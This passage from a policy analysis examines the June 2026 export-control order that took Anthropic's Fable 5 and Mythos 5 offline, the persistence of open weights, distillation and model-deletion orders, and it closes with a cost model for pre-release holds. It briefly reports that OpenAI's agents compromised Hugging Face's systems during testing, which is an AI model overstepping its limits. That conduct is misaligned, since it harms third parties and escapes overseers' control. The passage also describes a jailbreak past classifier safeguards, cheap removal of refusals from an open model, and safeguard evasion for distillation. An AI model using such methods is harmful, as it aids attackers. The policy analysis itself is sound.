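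CFIUS also has a team dedicated to finding deals. The antitrust agencies investigated hardly any of the newly exempt mergers, so p was close to zero in Wollmann's study. The study shows that a legal power deters few companies when officials seldom use it, but not how many companies it would deter if officials used it in, say, a third of the serious cases.

CFIUS also offers safe harbor, which gives companies a reason to file voluntarily. Merger law has no equivalent because it requires companies to file, so a company that reports a merger and gets through the waiting period can still be sued over it years later, as Meta was. Wollmann's results therefore probably overstate how many foreign buyers would stay silent under a voluntary system.

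But the threat of a forced sale may deter some foreign buyers less than a breakup threat deters rivals that merge to raise prices, even if the government is equally likely to find both deals. The rivals need to stay merged to make money, so a breakup takes away most of what they wanted. A foreign buyer that wants source code or customer records may need to own the company for only a few months to get them.

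The two systems also require advance notice of different deals. Merger law goes mainly by size, which makes some sense for competition, although the dialysis study shows that small deals can do damage too. Size is a poor guide to security risk. Jupiter and EMCORE's chip business each sold for less than the lower of the figures given for the merger threshold before 2001.

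## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US government for the first time forced a company to withdraw a leading AI model after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and on a related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both for every customer that night. On June 26, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

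### From a tip to a shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around such safeguards.

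Officials knew the launch of Fable 5 was coming. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified the government several times and that officials did not object. But some officials were already uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for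 emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials there sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. Amazon's tip reached the government two days after the release, whereas CFIUS took four years to learn of the Jupiter Systems purchase.

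Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic kept them running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic complied, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. HSF Kramer (2026) describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the Commerce Department's directive, but in the hour-by-hour account, the 90-minute ultimatum came before the directive.

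### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually does this through published rules, but it can also send one company an "is-informed" letter requiring a license for particular transactions. Such a letter needs no public notice or comment period. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was broader, covering foreign nationals everywhere.

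That included many people living in the United States. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Anthropic therefore needed a license even to let its own foreign employees use the two models. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all of them, including Americans. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

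The government apparently wanted the models shut down for everyone. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick back when he realized that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that officials used a rule about foreigners because no other law gave them a clear and immediate way to stop a model inside the United States. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to recalling a product.

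Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the department cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The rule also applied to Canadians, which the second provision does not readily explain.

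A more basic legal doubt is whether export controls cover the use of a hosted model, since users never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

The government could reply that access to a model amounts to a slow transfer of its technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers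 a different theory, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed for cyberattack tools. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answers. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible on its face, and the evidence seems to support little more than that.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a license requirement, S&P Global (2026) reported. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans had asked a narrower question, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice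 process in the emerging technologies statute, one of the two provisions it relied on. Kessler's general answer about is-informed letters does not settle that question.

### What Anthropic disputed

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It called the flaws minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models on this ground would stop nearly all new releases.

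Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but others shared its view. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter dated June 14 asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Christakis notes a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5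 had the same capabilities. Their view matters more than the company's own tests, though the officials are unnamed.

All this makes it likely that what Amazon demonstrated was harmless, but easy bugs are a poor test of whether a skilled attacker could have used the same bypass to reach the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities, but officials had less than a day between Jassy's call and the ultimatum to check this themselves. Kessler insisted that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not make clear whether it ran them before the letter.

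### The terms for restoring access

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by June 14. According to the same US official, the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found its changes inadequate and asked for more. On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until July 1.

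The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI had rejected the first fixes.

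According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also publicly promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing.

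These terms resemble a CFIUS mitigation agreement, except that they extend to models Anthropic had not yet built. Anthropic also received no equivalent of safe harbor. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, whereas CFIUS could not reopen a cleared deal because of changed circumstances alone.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

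While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 partners on June 26, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported.

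OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* states that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The administration approved a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The public therefore waited about 12 days under what amounted to a pre-release hold, although no law or formal order required one.

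The Anthropic shutdown probably made OpenAI more willing to accept this. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary framework in a June 2 executive order. A developer with a model at this level could expect the government to notice it and had just seen Anthropic's models withdrawn. Under those conditions, the threat of a later order should make companies come forward early. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the shutdown, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation.

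### Emergency, improvisation or retaliation

The case for the order starts with Anthropic's own warning that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. A partner the company trusted then reported a way past them. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) includes an account by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that they imposed the controls "reluctantly". Acting in error would deprive customers of a product for a few weeks, whereas waiting in error might let criminals or foreign intelligence services break into systems that no later order could protect. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says they never raised this when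 discussing the jailbreak.

This is a good argument for a pause of several days. It is less convincing for a shutdown of almost three weeks, because outside experts had challenged the finding by the first weekend. The government can partly answer that CAISI and the NSA reportedly objected to the first fixes, but it has not published the tests behind those objections.

Critics of the process can accept that the worry was sincere and still object to how officials acted. Officials let the launch go ahead, then forced a withdrawal under a standard that no developer could have looked up. One official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, but did not explain how a company would measure that. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls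 this the worst version of a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the administration itself does not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it. If GPT-5.5 could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, a consistent rule would have restricted both models or neither.

The suspicion of a political motive comes from a dispute in the months before the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the department had labeled it a supply chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that a federal judge found no "legitimate basis" for the claim that Anthropic might become a saboteur. However, PBS reported that an appeals court later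 ruled against the company in the same dispute. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

Sacks denied any connection between the order and the earlier disputes. The treatment of GPT-5.6 partly supports that denial, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration and still had to hold back its model. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a binding order, but Anthropic had first turned down a request. Hegseth's remark shows that one senior official was pleased, but it doesn't show that the feud caused the decision.

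On the public evidence, officials most likely had a real concern and no agreed way to judge how serious it was. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate. But without published criteria, the government cannot easily rebut the charge of favoritism, because it cannot show that it applied the same standard to everyone.

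### How the order compares with a CFIUS case

| | CFIUS and a closed deal | The June 12 order |
|---|---|---|
| Time from closing or release to the order | 612 days for HieFo, more than five years for Jupiter | 3 days |
| Time from the order to its main effect | 60 days to a sale of HieFo, 10½ months until Jupiter's owner lost control | Under 5 hours |
| Finding | Credible evidence that the owner might threaten national security, and no other adequate law | Under one of the provisions cited, an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries |
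| Who decides | The President, after a review by several agencies | The Commerce Secretary, at the President's direction, with no formal interagency review |
| Notice of evidence | The owner sees the unclassified evidence and can answer it before the President decides | Anthropic says it had only a verbal account |
| Deadline for the government | Normally 105 days from acceptance of a notice | None announced for restoring access |
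| Court review | Courts can examine the procedure but not the President's findings | A customer sued over the department's authority, but Anthropic did not sue |

Much of the difference in speed comes from what each order required. HieFo had to find a buyer that CFIUS would accept, while Anthropic only had to block access to models on servers that it or its cloud providers controlled. The rest comes from the Anthropic order being issued without the disclosure and chance to reply that CFIUS owes an owner, which are difficult to complete in an afternoon.

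CFIUS can get around this problem by imposing interim measures during a review that must end by a deadline. The June letter worked much like an interim measure, but it came with no formal review, and the government had no deadline to justify the restriction or drop it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so this uncertainty gave it a strong reason to settle.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's statutory authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to intervene. In *Ralls*, the appeals court worried that interim CFIUS orders could expire before any judge ruled on them, and an AI model shutdown of less than three weeks raises the same problem.

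The episode shows that a government can have a hosted model stopped within hours, even one available worldwide and through several cloud companies. This depended on the developer being subject to American law and choosing to comply. Anthropic had refused the same demand when it was made by telephone that afternoon.

It is unknown whether anyone used Fable 5 to do harm in its three days online. Anthropic said on June 12, the day of the order, that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but that was too early for a thorough search. The company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have reviewed all three days later.

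The letter would have had much less effect if Anthropic had published the model's weights. It also did not affect Kimi K2.7, which found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests.

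## What cannot be withdrawn after an AI release

The June 2026 shutdown ended access to two hosted models within hours. But a government may also want to remove every copy of a model's weights, erase the knowledge and other models that people derived from its outputs, and repair any harm already done.

| What an order might try to reverse | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Yes, often within hours, if the developer complies | Only on services within the government's reach; anyone with a copy can keep running it |
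| Copies of the weights | Yes, unless someone has stolen one | Only on large public sites and known servers, not on private machines or most hosts abroad |
| Knowledge and models derived from the outputs | Mostly no, though a court may be able to make a company delete a derived model | Mostly no, and the developer usually has no record of the outputs |
| Harm already done | No, though the developer's records may help to limit it | No, and there are no central records to help |

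Hosting a model makes the most difference to access and copies, because the developer controls both. Even then, users already have the outputs by the time an order arrives, and may have acted on them. Publishing weights can't be reversed, and Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that meaningful control over an irreversible decision exists only while someone can still prevent or constrain it.

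Control over copies of a hosted model also depends on security. Wasil, Smith and colleagues warned in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights might significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. Shutting down the hosted model would still cut off the developer's customers, but the thief would have a working copy, possibly somewhere unknown to officials.

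### Why published weights persist

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, at first only as a hosted model. Moonshot promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by November 4, and it published them that day on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model completely during the 12 days before the weights were published, but since then it has been able to withdraw only its own copies.

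The weights are easy to copy. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At four bits per parameter, the format Moonshot used for the previous version, the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk and downloads in a little over three hours at one gigabit per second. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release, which is fast for a government but would have been too slow to stop people from copying a file this size.

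Copies also spread on public sites. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* shows that a user copied an earlier Kimi model, including its 62 weight files, to a separate page. If Moonshot deleted its original, that copy would stay up until the user or Hugging Face removed it.

Other hosts are outside the United States. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a page for the previous version, is on the Chinese platform GitCode and links to another Chinese site, ModelScope. A US court could order Hugging Face to remove a model but would have little power over either Chinese site. A Chinese host also might not need American chips to run K3.1 Pro, since TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for the model on its own AI systems.

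Modified versions are harder to find than exact copies. A developer can train the weights further or compress them, then rename the result, and a search for files identical to the originals will miss it. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

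Modification can also remove a model's safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a test on the newest open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The model refused about 95 percent of harmful requests. After modifications that cost an estimated $4,400, it refused 3 to 6 percent. The developer of a hosted model can correct a weakness for every user at once, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. Moonshot or Zhipu can publish corrected versions of their open models, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep it.

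Precautions therefore last longest when a developer takes them before publishing. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model solved 81 percent, and the previous version solved 33.3 percent. A user can't restore the missing knowledge by switching off a filter, though further training might put some of it back. The reduction was also small, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

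### Two earlier withdrawals

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published the WizardLM-2 family of models, then took it down within hours. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. The researchers had missed a required test for toxic output.

When Microsoft took down WizardLM-2 8x22B, it was already too late to recall the weights. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. The hosting company OctoAI was already running it for customers, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Novita AI, another host, still advertised it in October 2025 on its page *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b*. In July 2026,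 more than two years after the takedown, a copy posted by someone outside Microsoft was still on Hugging Face.

The takedown's only lasting effect may have been to prevent the release of a model with 70 billion parameters. Microsoft's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024), the description that accompanied the release, lists that model as one of three. Microsoft apparently had not posted its weights before the takedown and never did.

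WizardLM-2 shows that a developer can't recall weights by deleting its own copy, even within a day. It is weaker evidence about what a government order could do. Microsoft doesn't appear to have taken anyone to court over the copies, and the model's open license made that difficult. By threatening GitHub and Hugging Face with penalties, a government could probably have removed most of the copies ordinary users would find, though not the ones on private machines.

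Google's partial withdrawal of its Gemma model in 2025 was much narrower. After Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had generated a false and serious criminal allegation against her, Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying models and building applications with them. The company said it had never meant Gemma to answer factual questions from the public, and it kept the model available to developers through its programming interface.

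When Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, casual users lost their easiest way to reach it through Google. The open weights remained available, and people who had already downloaded them could keep using them. The removal was sensible if Google's aim was to stop casual users from mistaking Gemma for a reliable source of facts. If the model had had a dangerous ability, the removal would have done almost nothing to keep people from using it.

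### How long it would take to remove Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The inquiry began in April with letters to companies, and the chairs examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples.

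The foreword to a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that replacing AI models "can take months of work", though tracing them is far harder than locating equipment. It says that removing foreign technology once it is embedded takes years and costs billions, but its examples are drones and the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion program to replace. The chairs still fear a repeat of the Huawei program if the country waits five years. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, wrote that, according to the report, removing the models themselves later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

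DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Lawmakers were questioning the company about its Chinese models, so it had some reason to make switching sound easy. Even so, software that calls one model can often call another after modest changes, whereas someone has to climb a tower to replace a Huawei radio.

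These estimates measure how long a company would take to stop using a model. After switching, DoorDash might still have the old weights on a backup disk, and thousands of other people might have them too. A six-month deadline could therefore give a cooperative company enough time to stop using the model yet do nothing to eliminate copies of it.

The government would also have to find the users. Bot Mutiny notes that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, so Chinese developers' sales records would not identify them as users. The chairs want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Like CFIUS's mandatory declarations, it would help most with companies that obey the law.

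### What outlasts the shutdown of a hosted model

Most of what users keep after a shutdown, such as code, summaries and translations, is harmless. A government is unlikely to want it back, and deleting it would punish customers who had done nothing wrong.

Software flaws are the clearest example of information that remains dangerous after a model is shut down. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the user can remember it or pass it on in a short description. Whether or not the model is still running, attackers can exploit the flaw until the software's maker issues a fix and customers install it. Withdrawing the model cannot erase what its users learned, just as the sale of Jupiter Systems could not erase what engineers in Shenzhen had learned.

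Shutting down a released model can help attackers for a time. An attacker who has already collected software flaws no longer needs the model, while defenders lose a tool they were using to find and fix the same flaws. How much this matters depends on who was ahead when access ended. If attackers had only just begun, ending everyone's access might still be the better choice.

Some hosted models also act on other computers, for example by changing files or opening accounts. Switching off the model stops it from doing more but doesn't reverse those changes. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and testing, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Even after such agents are switched off, the affected organization has to find out what they did and repair it.

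Hosting a model lets the developer keep records of requests and answers, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Fable 5. If officials discover a danger within that period, the developer can search the records for misuse, warn the makers of affected software and perhaps identify the users responsible. An order could require these steps, which might prevent more harm than ending access a day earlier. The developer has no such records when someone runs open weights on a private machine.

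### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation can also copy a hosted model's abilities into other models, where they can remain after the hosted model is withdrawn. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*, this involves tens of thousands of queries. A developer collects prompts on chosen subjects, such as programming problems, sends them to the stronger model, and discards the poor answers. It then trains its own model to give answers similar to the rest. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, which provides a training signal even where there is no answer to copy.

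According to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*, OpenAI told a House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had evaded its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, so its account alone would not be strong evidence. But Bot Mutiny reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies, including the NSA, assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

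Shutting down the stronger model stops new answers, but the developer still has the answers it stored and any model it has trained on them. The answers can be collected quickly. Fifty thousand requests over the three days that Fable 5 was first online would average about 12 a minute, which a handful of accounts could send. The collection may go unnoticed at the time because each request can look like ordinary work.

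If the second developer then publishes its own weights, nobody can recall the file, which now contains some of the hosted model's abilities. A hosted release can therefore gain some of the permanence of open weights, after a delay and without the original developer's consent.

Distillation doesn't reproduce the whole model, however. The new model learns mainly from the kinds of answers its developer collected, and much of its ability comes from its own earlier training. There is no reliable public measure of how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from American models. The original model's developer can also look for suspicious requests and block the accounts sending them, which makes copying slower and more expensive. A rival may therefore have only a small, patchy set of answers if access is shut down early, but most of what it wanted if the shutdown comes late.

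### Orders to delete a model

The nearest existing remedy for a derived model is an order to delete a model that a company built on improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC has used it in several cases:

- In 2019 it ordered the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica to destroy data it had taken from Facebook users, along with any algorithms that came from the data. The firm had already gone bankrupt.
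- In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models that it had developed with its users' pictures. The FTC had accused it of misleading them.
- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. It also paid $1.5 million.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

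The FTC's orders required companies to delete the model as well as the data. A company that deleted only the data could keep most of the benefit of having taken it, because the model would still contain what it had learned from the data.

These orders would be hard to use against a dangerous release. They depend on how a company obtained its data, and a developer can train a dangerous model on data it obtained lawfully. The government would need a different legal basis to order that model deleted. The FTC also obtained most of these orders through settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide how far the remedy extends.

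An order also binds only the parties it names and anyone the law lets it reach through those parties. Rite Aid could tell third parties to delete its images because it knew which companies had them. Moonshot doesn't know everyone who has downloaded K3.1 Pro, and strangers with a copy would have little reason to follow Moonshot's instructions.

It is also hard to verify that someone has deleted a model. Inspectors can confirm that the files are gone from a server, but they can't prove that no employee has a copy elsewhere. CFIUS has the same problem when an owner certifies that it has destroyed the technical files it acquired. A large American company might still comply, because an employee could report a violation and the penalties could be severe.

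A court might treat answers collected through fake accounts for distillation as improperly obtained data and order an American company to delete the model it trained on them. It is unsettled whether the FTC's precedents go that far, since they mainly protected consumers' personal information. A Chinese developer could ignore such an order. If an American company had innocently downloaded that developer's weights and built a product on them, a judge would have to decide whether to order the product destroyed because of someone else's misconduct.

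### How much the surviving copies matter

Old copies become less attractive over time. In 2024, WizardLM-2 was described as competitive with leading proprietary models, but few people would choose it for demanding work today. K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3 and more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's hacking test. Even if a government fails to recall a model, demand for it may nearly disappear within a year.

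A copy of a released model can still do everything it could do on the day of its release. People stop using it because a stronger model is available, and if that model is also open, the danger has grown. An old copy becomes safer only where defenses have improved since its release.

Software companies can often use a delay to fix the flaws that a model can find, and an attacker then gains much less from running it. A delay of a few months can therefore be valuable, even if the ability eventually spreads. The House chairs' foreword gives an idea of how long the delay might be. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

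Five months is enough to fix many flaws but perhaps not to update the systems at every hospital or bank. The foreword also describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a tool powered by a model from DeepSeek. These breaches are a reason to doubt that defenses already keep pace with open models. A five-month delay would help much less in fields where better protection takes years to build.

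The best argument for issuing an order even when copies will survive is that it would put pressure on large hosts. K3.1 Pro is cheap to store but expensive to run. Its 1.4 terabytes of weights alone would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200s, data-center chips with 141 gigabytes each. Most users would have to rent the model from a hosting company, and the US government can order American hosts to stop offering it. Smaller models are harder to control because many people can run them at home.

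Established companies may respond before an order. Anysphere plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", though it has made no decision and set no timetable (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Such companies would presumably act much faster under a legal ban, and DoorDash's estimates suggest that most could comply within months.

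Whether that would be enough depends on the danger. Bot Mutiny mentions research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request touched on politically sensitive subjects. If officials worry that such code will end up in American products, they can remove most of the risk by getting the large companies to switch to other models, even if a few users remain.

The answer is different if the worry is a deliberate attack. Criminals can rent servers abroad, and foreign governments can run a model on their own machines. IANS reports that one Chinese military project called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet. An order to American hosts would not affect that network. Getting most people to stop using a model also helps less the more damage one remaining user can do.

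## How to compare a hold before release with review afterwards

A short calculation can show when a hold prevents enough harm to justify delaying harmless models as well.

This comparison assumes that the government can review and withdraw models after release, whether or not it also has a hold. The choice is therefore between review alone and review with a hold, and it depends on whether the hold's benefits outweigh its harms. The table gives invented values for the seven quantities that determine this.

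| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Length of the hold in days | 30 |
| b | Benefit lost per day of waiting | 1 |
| q | Chance that a model is seriously dangerous | 0.02 |
| a | Share of dangerous models that the hold catches | 0.5 |
| h | Harm per day while a dangerous model is available | 50 |
| T | Days from release until withdrawal takes effect | 3 or 365 |
| R | Harm that persists after withdrawal | 0 at first |

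A hold costs bH for every model. It saves something only if the model is dangerous and the examiners notice, which has a probability of qa. The public then avoids the harm before withdrawal, hT, and the harm that would have persisted afterward, R. On average, adding a hold pays when:

bH < qa(hT + R)

The example measures good and harm in units of the good an ordinary model does in a day, and it assumes that a dangerous model does 50 units of harm a day. The real values are uncertain, and the example is mainly useful for showing which of them change the answer.

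### Hosted models and open weights

Suppose a hosted model is available for three days before it is withdrawn, as Fable 5 was. Holding it before release loses 1 × 30 = 30, which is more than the 0.02 × 0.5 × 50 × 3 = 1.5 it saves. Even if examiners caught every dangerous model, the hold would save only 3.

Suppose people keep using a dangerous open-weights model for a year, until better models or defenses make it unimportant. The saving rises to 0.02 × 0.5 × 50 × 365 = 182.5, about six times the loss from delaying release, so the hold is clearly worthwhile.

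Lasting harm, R, can make the hold the better choice for the hosted model. The hold breaks even when 0.01 × (150 + R) = 30, which gives R = 2,850, or 19 times the harm done in the three days online. Lasting harm could be that large if attackers used the three days to collect software flaws and then exploited them for months.

The next table shows the saving for other values of T and a, with R set back to zero. The hold is worthwhile where the saving is greater than 30.

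| Days until withdrawal takes effect (T) | Hold catches 10% (a = 0.1) | Hold catches 50% (a = 0.5) | Hold catches 90% (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 3 | 15 | 27 |
| 60 | 6 | 30 | 54 |
| 365 | 36.5 | 182.5 | 328.5 |

Even a poor examination justifies a hold if the model stays in use for a year, but no examination is good enough to justify one if the government can withdraw the model in three days. T also includes the time it takes someone to notice the danger. Officials heard about Fable 5 quickly because Amazon told them. If a danger in a hosted model went unnoticed for four months, the saving at a = 0.5 would be 60, twice the loss from the hold, even if the shutdown took only an hour.

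### Which models to hold, and for how long

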